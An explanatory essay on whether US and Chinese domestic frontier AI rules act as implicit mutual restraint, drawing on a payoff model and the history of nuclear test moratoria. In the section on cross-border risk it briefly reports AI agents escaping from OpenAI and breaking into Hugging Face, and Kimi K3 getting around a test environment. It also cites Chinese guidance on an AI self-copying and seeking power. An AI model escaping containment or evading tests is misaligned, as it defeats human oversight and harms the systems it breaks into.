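# US and Chinese domestic AI safety rules as implicit coordination

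## Two sets of national AI rules and the question they raise

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each regulates them under its own laws. China's central government requires companies to test and register public AI services before launch. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to plan for catastrophic risks, while the federal government relies on voluntary testing. As of early December 2026, no treaty links the two sets of rules, and both governments treat AI as an area of strategic rivalry.

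The rules nevertheless overlap. *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries, in their original languages, and finds common ground in both the risks they describe and the ways they propose to govern them. That overlap raises the question of whether the two countries already restrain each other without having agreed to.

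### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The most capable models keep changing, so a legislator who wants to regulate only them needs a threshold that a company can check before it starts work. Many laws and proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running large amounts of text and other data through it.

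For a standard language model, training takes about six operations for each parameter on each token (a word or piece of a word): two to run the token through the model and four to work out how the parameter should change. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is roughly 6 × N × D. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 10²⁶ FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, N counts only those. Multiplying the chips' combined speed by the training time also gives an estimate of the total. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40 percent of that speed in practice, they reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days.

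That figure recurs in regulation. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), describes 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP as a workable international reference range, provided that regulators also look at what a model can do and revise the range as algorithms improve. These conditions matter because compute is only a proxy for ability, and a better training method can produce the same skills with fewer operations.

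Some rules therefore add other criteria or drop compute altogether. The Illinois law covers models that use massive computing power and bring in more than $500 million a year (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). A federal order of June 2026 sets its threshold by a model's skill at cyber operations, which agencies measure with classified tests (law firm McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). GCSP reports that China has a special tier near 10²⁶ FLOP. However, the grading principle in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) refers to the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and gives no compute figure. A model could meet one country's definition of a frontier model but not the other's.

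### Frontier risk and why it crosses borders

Frontier risk is the risk of catastrophic harm from the most capable models. The harm could come from people misusing a model to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or to mount cyberattacks, or from the people in charge losing control of it. GCSP also includes large-scale persuasion and manipulation. The term does not cover privacy, copyright or lost jobs, although these take up much of AI policy in both countries.

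Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI. In general Chinese usage, the researchers wrote, it covers both a machine that stops following rules or human wishes and people who lose the ability to manage it. Since 2024, Chinese official guidance has explicitly included a scenario in which a future AI obtains outside resources, copies itself and seeks power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

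National borders offer little protection against most of these harms. A pathogen spreads regardless of where its maker got help, and an attack over the internet can start anywhere. Chinese companies also lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so the developer cannot recall a dangerous model after release. American models raise concern in China too, where the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure.

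Developers in both countries have already had containment failures. In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A month later, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times described both incidents. They make it easier to imagine an American model harming China or the reverse, though neither incident was such a case.

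An AI failure in one country could also affect the other politically. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, argued that a major failure or misuse would provoke a worldwide backlash and demands for sweeping restrictions, which would slow both countries whichever one caused it.

### Who makes the rules

China's main regulator of public AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, provides technical detail. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most influential AI standards body. TC260 writes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance on risks and countermeasures. The CAC supervises this work, and research institutes and companies take part. Ministries responsible for industry,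 science, foreign affairs and state security also influence AI policy.

The United States has no counterpart to the CAC. State legislatures have passed the binding rules on frontier risk. Congress can preempt, or override, state law, and members of the House have drafted bills that would do so. The White House acts through executive orders, which direct federal agencies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce and tests advanced models for national security risks.

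In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Asia Society observes that in both countries the people who know most about testing models often have no authority to regulate them, while officials with that authority lack the specialists to do the testing. It finds that no single US institution is in charge of evaluating models or deciding on their release.

### The main rules, 2023 to 2026

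- August 2023: China's interim measures on generative AI take effect, under which developers must give the government details of how they train their algorithms and pass safety tests, as Taipei Times (2024) summarised them.
- October 2023: President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report their training runs and test results to the federal government, an order that President Trump revokes in January 2025.
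- September 2024: TC260 publishes the first version of its safety framework.
- July 2025: Both countries issue AI action plans, which mention testing and emergency response but put growth first.
- September 2025: TC260 issues version 2.0, which adds a principle on preventing loss of control.
- Late 2025: California enacts SB 53 and New York enacts the RAISE Act, the first state laws on frontier risk.
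- December 2025: Trump signs an order on preempting state AI laws, which the law firm Lathrop GPM discusses in *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*.
- May 2026: The CAC and other Chinese agencies issue guidelines on AI agents.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary government access to some frontier models for up to 30 days before release.
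- 4 June 2026: Roll Call reports, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), on a House draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years.
- 6 July 2026: Illinois enacts a law that goes beyond safety plans to require yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).
- 23 July 2026: House members introduce the FRONTIER Act, which proposes federal audits and transparency reports, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
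- 14 September 2026: TC260 releases version 3.0 of the framework, an event that Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) records.
- 24 September 2026: China's commerce ministry announces that the two governments have held the first round of a new dialogue on AI.

### Could the rules work as mutual restraint?

Each government explains its rules by its own needs. In its June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House says America leads because of its industry's talent and "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". TC260's framework makes innovation and development its first priority and takes preventing safety risks as its starting point and aim. Neither passage presents domestic rules as something offered in return for the other country's rules.

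Rules that a government adopts for domestic reasons can still affect a rival's decisions. If officials in Beijing can see that American developers have to assess their models for catastrophic risks, they have less reason to fear that American companies will skip that work to get ahead, and less reason to let Chinese companies skip it. Officials in Washington can reason the same way about Chinese rules. If each government keeps its rules partly because the other does, without an agreement to do so, they are coordinating implicitly.

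Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will assume their rival has given up on safety in order to win. Information about the rival's rules could weaken that assumption, even if nobody wrote the rules for that purpose.

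There are three possible answers. Each government may be holding back deliberately because it expects the other to do the same. The rules may be similar by coincidence, because each set arose from separate domestic causes. Or the rules may be too weak to matter, restraining so little that neither side gains anything by relying on them. The last two answers can both be true, since rules that arose separately can also be weak.

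Few analysts argue outright that the convergence is deliberate. The Strategic Foresight Group, a research organisation, comes closest. GCSP presents the group's report on extreme AI risks with the remark that the convergence is "not a coincidence". The commentary explains that policymakers in very different systems have recognised the same dangers, but it describes the resulting rules as emerging independently. The two governments could therefore pass similar laws because they fear the same dangers, without either relying on the other to do so.

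Diplomacy offers slightly better evidence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). TC260 calls for research into common norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Both are moves toward cooperation, but neither shows that either country has kept a domestic rule because of the other. In the same week as Bessent's statement, Trump claimed a quite different understanding with Beijing, saying that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

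The case for coincidence has more support. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* points out that each country regulates AI much as it used to regulate the internet, with China using dense controls on information and markets and the United States relying on existing law, lawsuits and voluntary measures. Brookings's *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI* likewise traces China's licensing of generative AI to the CAC's habit of using licences to carry out its mandate. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* finds that the two governments reached similar positions in their 2025 action plans as Washington lowered the priority of safety and Beijing slowly raised it.

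Sheehan also belongs mostly in this camp. He recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own security "regardless of what the other does". But he wants the two governments to know more about each other's safeguards, because that could make the race less dangerous. On this view, the two countries' rules arose separately, but each country's rules may still come to reassure the other.

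Those who think the rules are too weak also point to this rivalry. Just Security concludes that neither government wants strong safety measures that competitors might ignore. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that portraying AI development as an arms race leads governments to cut rules at home and engage only cautiously abroad. If that is right, the two countries are influencing each other towards less regulation. Trump, for example, has argued that stronger rules could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

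The content of the rules partly supports this view. The law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* that the June 2026 order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or clearance for a model. In China, the gap is in company practice. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Chinese laboratories acknowledged tests for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted them, although evaluations at the Shanghai AI Laboratory had moved closer to American and British methods. However, China's mandatory registration and the audits that Illinois requires do bind companies. That does not settle whether they bind companies at the frontier, where restraint would mean giving something up.

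## How to tell mutual restraint from coincidence

*After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984), a study of how governments work together without a dominant power, distinguishes harmony from cooperation. In harmony, each government pursues its own interest without regard for the others, and its policies happen to help them reach their goals. In cooperation, the governments' policies conflict or could conflict, and each government adjusts to what the others want or are likely to want. If their policies conflict and no government tries to adjust, the result is discord.

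Suppose China makes developers test whether a model helps people build biological weapons. If officials in Beijing require the tests only to protect Chinese lives, the tests also protect Americans, but this is harmony rather than cooperation. If Beijing would drop the tests once American developers stopped running similar ones, the two countries are cooperating, whether or not they have ever discussed it. Keohane's formal definition of cooperation mentions negotiation, but he adds that coordination "need not involve bargaining or negotiation at all", because a government can change its policy just to avoid harming its partner.

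Frontier AI may be an exception to Keohane's view that harmony is rare in world politics. Verdier (2012), a paper on why states choose treaties or informal arrangements, argues that states prefer a treaty if a harm falls only on other countries, but that each has an interest in reducing the harm on its own if it also falls at home. A pathogen or cyberattack that someone made with an AI model's help could strike the model developer's own country first. When countries have similar rules on such risks, it is therefore worth taking harmony seriously before looking for a hidden bargain.

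### Restraint without an agreement

Rivals can restrain each other without a treaty through tacit bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), describes this as a process in which adversaries watch and interpret each other's behaviour, each knowing that the other is doing the same. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke (1987) define it as a state's attempt to influence another's policy choices through its behaviour rather than through diplomatic exchanges. One of their examples is a state at war that refrains from using chemical weapons in the hope that its opponent will do the same. They note that states seldom rely on actions alone, so an official dialogue on AI does not rule out tacit bargaining alongside it.

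In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argues that abstention becomes arms control when it rests on the expectation that each side will abstain only if the other does. He had in mind the pause in nuclear testing at the time, which no treaty covered. He suggested that a government could make a proposal by acting on it, and continue only as long as its rival did the same.

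Such steps are reciprocal unilateral measures, which a state takes by its own decision while expecting or inviting its rival to match them. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, compare three strategies that differ in how much they demand of the rival. Under graduated reciprocation, or GRIT, a state announces a series of conciliatory steps, takes several without waiting for a response and lets the rival choose how to answer. Under tit-for-tat, it takes one step and continues only if the rival follows. Under conditional reciprocity, before acting, it specifies what the rival must do in return. Bunn and Holloway define reciprocal unilateral measures more widely, including cuts a state makes with no particular expectation of a response, which come close to Keohane's harmony.

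Rivals who do not negotiate also need a limit that both can recognise. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) tested this informally with puzzles. In one, two commanders who could not communicate each had to choose a line on a map for their troops to hold, and their troops would clash unless the lines matched. Fourteen of 22 people on one side and 14 of 23 on the other drew the line along the river. Schelling concluded that tacit limits have to differ in kind from the alternatives, not just in degree. He argued that "no gas" worked in the Second World War because "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

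By that standard, a rule that nobody may release a frontier model without testing it is a better candidate for a tacit limit than a rule that developers should take reasonable care. A compute threshold is harder to classify. It is a point on a continuous scale, but people trying to coordinate tend to choose round numbers. When Schelling asked 41 people to name the same amount of money without conferring, all but three chose a power of ten. Only 12 chose the most popular answer, a million dollars, so two governments might both prefer a power of ten for their threshold and still choose different ones.

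### Why good compliance can mislead

Companies in both countries may obey their AI rules only because the rules require little of them. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes this argument about treaties. It describes a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals do not matter. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals switched to easier music.

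States also choose which obligations they accept. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so they suggest estimating it from conditions when states signed the treaty or from the trend beforehand. They cite the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals as a shallow agreement because most of the emission cuts came before ratification.

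Depth matters because deeper commitments are more tempting to break. In a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent, a threat to suspend the deal for two periods can sustain a 5 percent cut. Even a threat to end the deal permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

Downs and colleagues criticise scholars they call the managerial school, who attribute most violations to unclear treaties, weak administration or social and economic change, and see little need for punishment. Downs and colleagues concede that their own argument loses its force if states seldom face a real temptation to cheat. But the problem of selection also applies to domestic AI laws. Legislators choose which duties to impose, often after hearing from the affected companies, and they can choose duties that those companies already meet.

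### A small payoff model

A simple model helps to separate these possibilities. Two countries each decide whether to adopt a rule, such as mandatory testing before release. For each country, four numbers matter:

- b is the benefit of its own rule, such as fewer accidents at home.
- c is the cost of its rule if the rival has no such rule.
- c′ is the smaller cost if the rival has one too.
- s is the benefit it gets from the rival's rule, such as a lower risk of attacks that use the rival's models.

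The cost is higher for a country that acts alone because its companies may fall behind foreign competitors or move work abroad. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, argue that moving is cheaper for digital services than for makers of bulky goods, which governments can seize at a port. They also find that moving to evade rules is fairly rare, partly because companies know that governments can apply their laws abroad. Falling behind competitors may therefore explain more of the gap between c and c′ than relocation does.

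If both countries adopt the rule, each gets b + s − c′. If only one adopts it, that country gets b − c and its rival gets s. If neither adopts it, both get zero. So a country gains by matching a rival's rule if b is greater than c′, and by acting alone if b is greater than c. The table gives one country's payoffs in the four cases.

| Case | Condition | b, s, c, c′ | Both adopt | It adopts alone | Rival adopts alone | Neither adopts |
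|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | b > c | 4, 4, 3, 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance | c′ < b < c | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 5 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Free-riding | b < c′ < b + s | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 3 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| No restraint | b + s < c′ | 1, 1, 4, 3 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 0 |

In harmony, the country adopts the rule whatever the rival does, although it gains more if the rival adopts one too. The country gets 7 by adopting and 4 by abstaining if the rival adopts, and 1 by adopting and 0 by abstaining if the rival does not.

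In an assurance game, each country prefers to match its rival. Adopting the rule gives a country 5 rather than 4 if its rival also has the rule, but −1 rather than 0 if its rival does not. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which both countries have the rule and one in which neither does. Both would be better off with the rule, but they can remain without it if each doubts that the other will adopt it.

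If a country puts the chance that its rival has the rule at p, it gains by adopting the rule itself when p is greater than (c − b)/(c − c′). With these numbers, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. The formula leaves out s, the benefit of the rival's rule, because the country receives it whether or not it has a rule of its own. Fear of the rival's models is therefore not enough to justify a domestic rule. The rival's rule changes the decision by reducing the burden of the domestic rule from c to c′.

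Free-riding is harder to overcome. Both countries would rather have two rules (a payoff of 3) than none (0), but each would do even better by dropping its own rule while its rival keeps one (4). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the countries face this choice repeatedly, the threat of permanently losing the rival's restraint can keep both rules in place, provided that both countries care enough about the future and notice cheating soon enough.

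Suppose each country values the next period at a fraction d of the present one, and a country that cheats benefits for k periods before its rival notices and drops its own rule. Restraint holds if dᵏ is at least (c′ − b)/s, which here is one quarter. If d is 0.9, restraint survives a delay of up to 13 periods. If leaders think the race will end soon and d is only 0.5, it survives a delay of only up to two periods.

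In the last case, even a binding treaty would leave each country worse off (−1) than having no rules (0), so neither has a reason to restrain itself.

The two countries may be in different positions. One may adopt a rule for domestic reasons (harmony), while the other keeps its rule only because the first has one (assurance). The first country's rule would then influence the second's, but implicit coordination requires influence in both directions.

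Nobody knows the actual values of b, c and s, and governments do not work through such tables before legislating. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) repeats Schelling's warning that game-theoretic solutions may have little influence on world affairs unless states can also reach them by less sophisticated means. The model is more useful for sorting cases than for predicting what the US or China will do.

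### The four checks

Both countries would have the rule in a harmony game, a successful assurance game, or a prisoner's dilemma solved by repetition, so we can't tell these cases apart by comparing the two laws. Checking cost, visibility, awareness and conditionality can help.

A rule passes the cost check if it makes a country forgo something it would otherwise do. Good evidence would be a developer delaying a release, removing a capability or paying for substantial new tests because the law requires it. A law fails if companies can comply by publishing policies they already had. Following Downs and colleagues, an analyst can estimate what would have happened without the law from company practice just before it or from the earlier trend. The analyst can also compare developers just outside the law's scope. The cost must also concern frontier risk, since a company may spend heavily on checks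 for political content without giving up anything in its frontier work. Even a costly rule can be a case of harmony. In the table, the country bears a cost of 3 for a benefit of 4, so it would adopt the rule even if the other country did not.

Visibility is whether the rival can see that the rule imposes a burden. In the assurance example, a government that cannot become more than 50% confident in the other side's restraint will not adopt the rule, even if the other side faithfully applies its own. In the free-riding example, slow detection makes cheating worthwhile. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) lists deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, and problems of interpretation and control as things that can go wrong between states in an arms race. The text of a law is weak evidence because it does not show whether anyone enforces it. Test results,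 penalties against named companies and audits that outsiders can examine are stronger evidence. A rule fails this check if its enforcement leaves no evidence that the other government could find and trust.

The awareness check tests whether each government counts on the other's restraint, which takes more than knowing that the other country has an AI law. A rule would pass if officials on both sides relied on the other country's rule in their own decisions. For example, a ministry might advise that mandatory testing would not put its developers at a disadvantage because the other country's developers faced it too. Such reasoning might appear in legislative testimony, internal assessments or explanatory notes to a bill. The rule fails if officials routinely describe the rival as unregulated, even if scholars in both countries know that it isn't.

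Finally, conditionality is whether one government would change course if the other did. Downs and Rocke's simulation of an arms race shows why this is hard to establish. One type of rival copies the other side's last move, while another keeps building up regardless. Suppose both sides have been adding five weapons a turn. Either type of rival will add five more, so the other side can't tell which type it faces. If that side then adds only two, a rival that copies will also add two on the next turn, while a rival set on its own course will still add five.

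While both countries keep their AI rules, a rule that is conditional on the other country's restraint looks the same as an unconditional one, so the best evidence comes when one side makes a change. If one country repealed its testing requirement and the other then relaxed its own, citing the repeal, that would be evidence that the second country's rule was conditional. If the second country instead kept its requirement for years or tightened it, that would be evidence against. The response need not match the original change exactly. Keohane, in *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986), uses "specific reciprocity" for exchanges of equivalent value between particular partners, but a looser response can also be conditional. Two governments may also relax their rules together because both faced the same commercial pressure, so an analyst needs some record of their reasons as well as the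 order of events. Even when one country does relax its rule in response to the other, this shows only that the rule was conditional, and by then the restraint has broken down.

A rule that requires little sacrifice is too weak to matter as restraint. If a rule does require sacrifice but the country would keep it even if its rival dropped its own, it is a case of harmony, and it may resemble the rival's rule for reasons unrelated to strategy. If governments see and count on each other's rules but would not change their own in response, the rules offer reassurance but are not mutual restraint. Implicit coordination requires the rules in both countries to pass all four checks.

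### Motives that nobody can observe

Governments seldom explain fully why they keep a law, and their explanations may be false. Schelling admitted in his 1956 essay that an observer can rarely tell with confidence whether someone uses a tactic by calculation, intuition or accident. A sceptic might conclude that no evidence could satisfy the awareness and conditionality checks.

An analyst can judge a rule's cost and visibility without knowing anyone's motives. A government's response when its rival changes course can also reveal whether its restraint depends on the rival's, even if its reasons stay private. Why a government keeps a rule matters more than why it adopted it. For example, a legislature may pass a law after a scandal at home, and officials may later resist its repeal because the rival has a similar one.

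A government that restrains itself only on condition that its rival does the same also has a reason to make that condition known, because the threat to drop a rule can influence a rival only if the rival has some idea of it. Schelling warned in his 1960 essay that an adversary can easily misread a stabilising step if it does not understand the step's purpose or conditions. He thought a government that explained its policy clearly at home would be well on the way to conveying it abroad. Mutual restraint is therefore less likely if neither government's hearings, speeches or official explanations ever connect its rules to the other's. This evidence is not conclusive, because rivals may respect a limit that both publicly denounce, as Schelling also observed.

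Analysts can also mistake coincidence for mutual restraint. Schelling inferred that each side must have paused nuclear tests partly because the other was abstaining, but he reasoned from their incentives, without a record of their decisions. Someone could tell a similar story about almost any two countries with similar laws. A plausible incentive is a reason to look for evidence that each country's restraint depends on the other's, but it should not count as that evidence. If neither country has yet changed its rules in a way that would test the other, this dependence remains unproven, and a government that counts on its rival's restraint is taking a risk it cannot measure.

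## Nuclear test moratoria, 1958 to today

Rival powers have stopped testing nuclear weapons several times without a treaty requiring it. These moratoria come close to Schelling's idea of abstaining on the condition that the other side does too. Governments also tended to announce their conditions publicly, so the moratoria are good cases for trying out the four checks. The table scores five episodes. A plain "pass" means the check holds for the main rivals on both sides.

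| Episode | Cost | Visibility | Awareness | Conditionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–61: United States, Britain, Soviet Union | Pass | Partial | Pass | Pass for the US, mixed for the Soviet Union |
| 1963: tests in the atmosphere | Weak | Pass | Pass | Declared, but no one broke the pause |
| 1985–87: Soviet Union alone | Soviet side only | Partial | Fail | Soviet side only |
| 1992–96: United States and Russia, with China still testing | Pass | Pass | Pass | In US law, but loosely applied |
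| 1996 to today: United States, Russia, China | Pass, though lower for the US | Pass for large tests, fail for very small ones | Pass, now in doubt | Unsettled |

### The pause of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union became the first to announce a halt, reserving the right to resume if the United States and Britain continued. Both continued, since the Americans had a large series planned for that summer. Meanwhile, Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva to consider whether a ban could be policed, and proposed a network of about 180 control posts. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, US President Eisenhower (1958) welcomed their conclusion that supervision was technically possible. He offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October if the Soviet Union did not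 test either.

Soviet leaders considered themselves released from their promise by the Western tests. They resumed testing at the end of September and conducted two more tests after the talks had opened. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower replied that the United States was no longer bound by its offer but would continue its suspension "for the time being". He would reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon stop testing too. The Soviet Union did stop, and none of the three powers tested for almost three years.

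The nuclear powers had prepared for the pause by testing heavily. The United States conducted 77 tests in 1958 alone, so the first months of restraint were a smaller sacrifice than they appeared. The sacrifice grew as weapons laboratories accumulated designs they could not test. A year into the pause, Time reported that Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York wanted to resume testing, perhaps underground, so that the country would not fall behind.

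Underground tests were also hard to detect. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, Secretary of State Christian Herter told colleagues in December 1959 that estimates of the Geneva network's ability to monitor them had rested largely on a single explosion. Data from later American tests suggested that the network's threshold was about 20 kilotons (the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT) rather than 5. A telegram from the same month, included in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, concluded that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing.

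On 29 December, Eisenhower (1959) announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the suspension would end in two days. He said the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but would announce any resumption in advance, and that it would continue laboratory-type experiments. Los Alamos then conducted dozens of tiny nuclear experiments, each releasing less fission energy than a pound of TNT. These experiments foreshadowed a later dispute over what counts as a test.

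Even without a promise from Washington, the pause lasted another 20 months. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It began two days later and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet leaders must have decided on it well before the announcement. President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed that all three countries at least not test in the atmosphere. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. The United States resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962.

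This sequence is strong evidence that American restraint was conditional, because it outlasted every formal commitment and ended within about two weeks of the Soviet breach. The Soviet record is harder to interpret. In 1958, Soviet leaders abandoned a halt that the West had not matched, which fits a conditional policy. In 1961, however, they resumed testing while the United States and Britain were still abstaining. They cited Western threats over Berlin and French tests, which had begun in 1960. They may have counted French tests as Western ones, or their restraint may have come to depend on something other than American behaviour.

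### Kennedy's speech and Osgood's theory

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy said the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He also announced new treaty talks in Moscow. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

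Kennedy's pause was easy to monitor because atmospheric tests scatter radioactive debris that other countries can collect far away. Both sides also gave up little by pausing, since they had finished large atmospheric test series in late 1962 and could continue testing underground. The treaty replaced the pause before either side had to respond to a violation by the other.

The speech became the standard example of GRIT, the strategy of taking several conciliatory steps without waiting for the rival to respond. The psychologist Charles Osgood described the strategy in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He thought each side in the Cold War was likely to dismiss the other's proposals as tricks, so he advised a government to choose steps its rival could verify and to carry out each one on schedule, while keeping enough weapons to deter an attack. If the rival reciprocated, the next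 step could be larger.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the months after the speech as a trial of the theory in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced a halt to production of strategic bombers. The two governments also agreed to set up a direct communications link. Etzioni concluded that these events broadly supported the theory. But Khrushchev had other reasons to want an agreement after the Cuban missile crisis and his break with China, and the West had already proposed a partial ban in 1962. The speech may have hastened a treaty that both sides already wanted.

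Other researchers looked for evidence beyond this episode. Svenn Lindskold's 1978 review of laboratory experiments found that people cooperated more with a partner who announced conciliatory moves and then made them. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman analysed four decades of recorded events between the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and found that the governments reciprocated but each also tended to keep doing what it had done before. The laboratory results are clearer, but the players had far less to lose than a government does.

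### The Soviet moratorium that Washington did not match

Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. He extended the halt several times, much as Osgood would have advised, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. In December 1986, the Soviet government said it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February.

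The Reagan administration gave several reasons for refusing. It argued that the Soviet Union had just finished an intensive series of tests and could easily pause. It wanted to test to maintain existing warheads and develop new ones, and its missile defence programme included research on a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. It also distrusted the monitoring. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, arguments over Soviet cheating had stalled a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Reagan eventually opened negotiations on new verification rules for that treaty and a companion agreement, and both countries ratified the two agreements in 1990 (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

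Better visibility alone would probably not have persuaded Washington to stop testing. In 1986, the Soviet Union allowed a private American group to install seismometers near its main test site in Kazakhstan, but the United States kept testing. A conciliatory step gives a rival an opportunity to reciprocate, but the rival still needs a reason to do so. In the terms of the payoff model, the administration seems to have seen a halt as a case of "no restraint", in which the losses from stopping would outweigh the combined benefit of both sides' restraint.

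### The American law of October 1992

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in October 1990, and Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium in October 1991, which Russia later extended. France suspended its tests in April 1992. Many members of Congress wanted the United States to suspend its tests too, and they used an annual energy and water spending bill to bring this about.

The terms changed as the bill went through Congress. In the floor debate recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (1992), Senator Bennett Johnston said that the House had approved a one-year halt unless the former Soviet Union tested, and that his own committee had proposed to allow tests for safety. Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell then offered a longer plan that ended in a flat ban, with no exception for foreign tests. The bill that President George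 H. W. Bush signed on 2 October included an exception to the ban if any foreign state tested.

Section 507 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 102-377* (1992) had five main parts:

- From October 1992 to the end of June 1993, the United States could not conduct underground tests.
- From July 1993, it could test only after the president had sent Congress a report and Congress had let 90 days pass without blocking it. Each report had to include a schedule for resuming talks with Russia and a plan for a multilateral ban by 30 September 1996.
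- A report could provide for at most five tests in its period, with a total of 15 over four fiscal years.
- The tests had to serve the safety of warheads with specified modern features, such as explosives that are hard to set off by accident. The president could seek one reliability test per period and could also let Britain conduct one test, which counted towards the limit.
- After 30 September 1996, the United States could not test underground "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". If one did, the prohibition would lift.

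The law passes the cost check because it stopped work already under way. Few domestic rules leave such clear evidence of what would have happened without them. During the debate, Johnston said the government planned four or five tests that year. The last American test, Divider, took place on 23 September 1992. Kimball (2026) notes in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that the next one, a joint test with Britain called Icecap, was nearly ready when the law halted it. The tower built for Icecap still stands in Nevada.

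Bush objected to this conditionality in his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (1992), saying that the law made American testing "dependent on actions by another country" instead of the nation's own security needs. He promised to seek new legislation that would permit a modest number of tests regardless of what other countries did.

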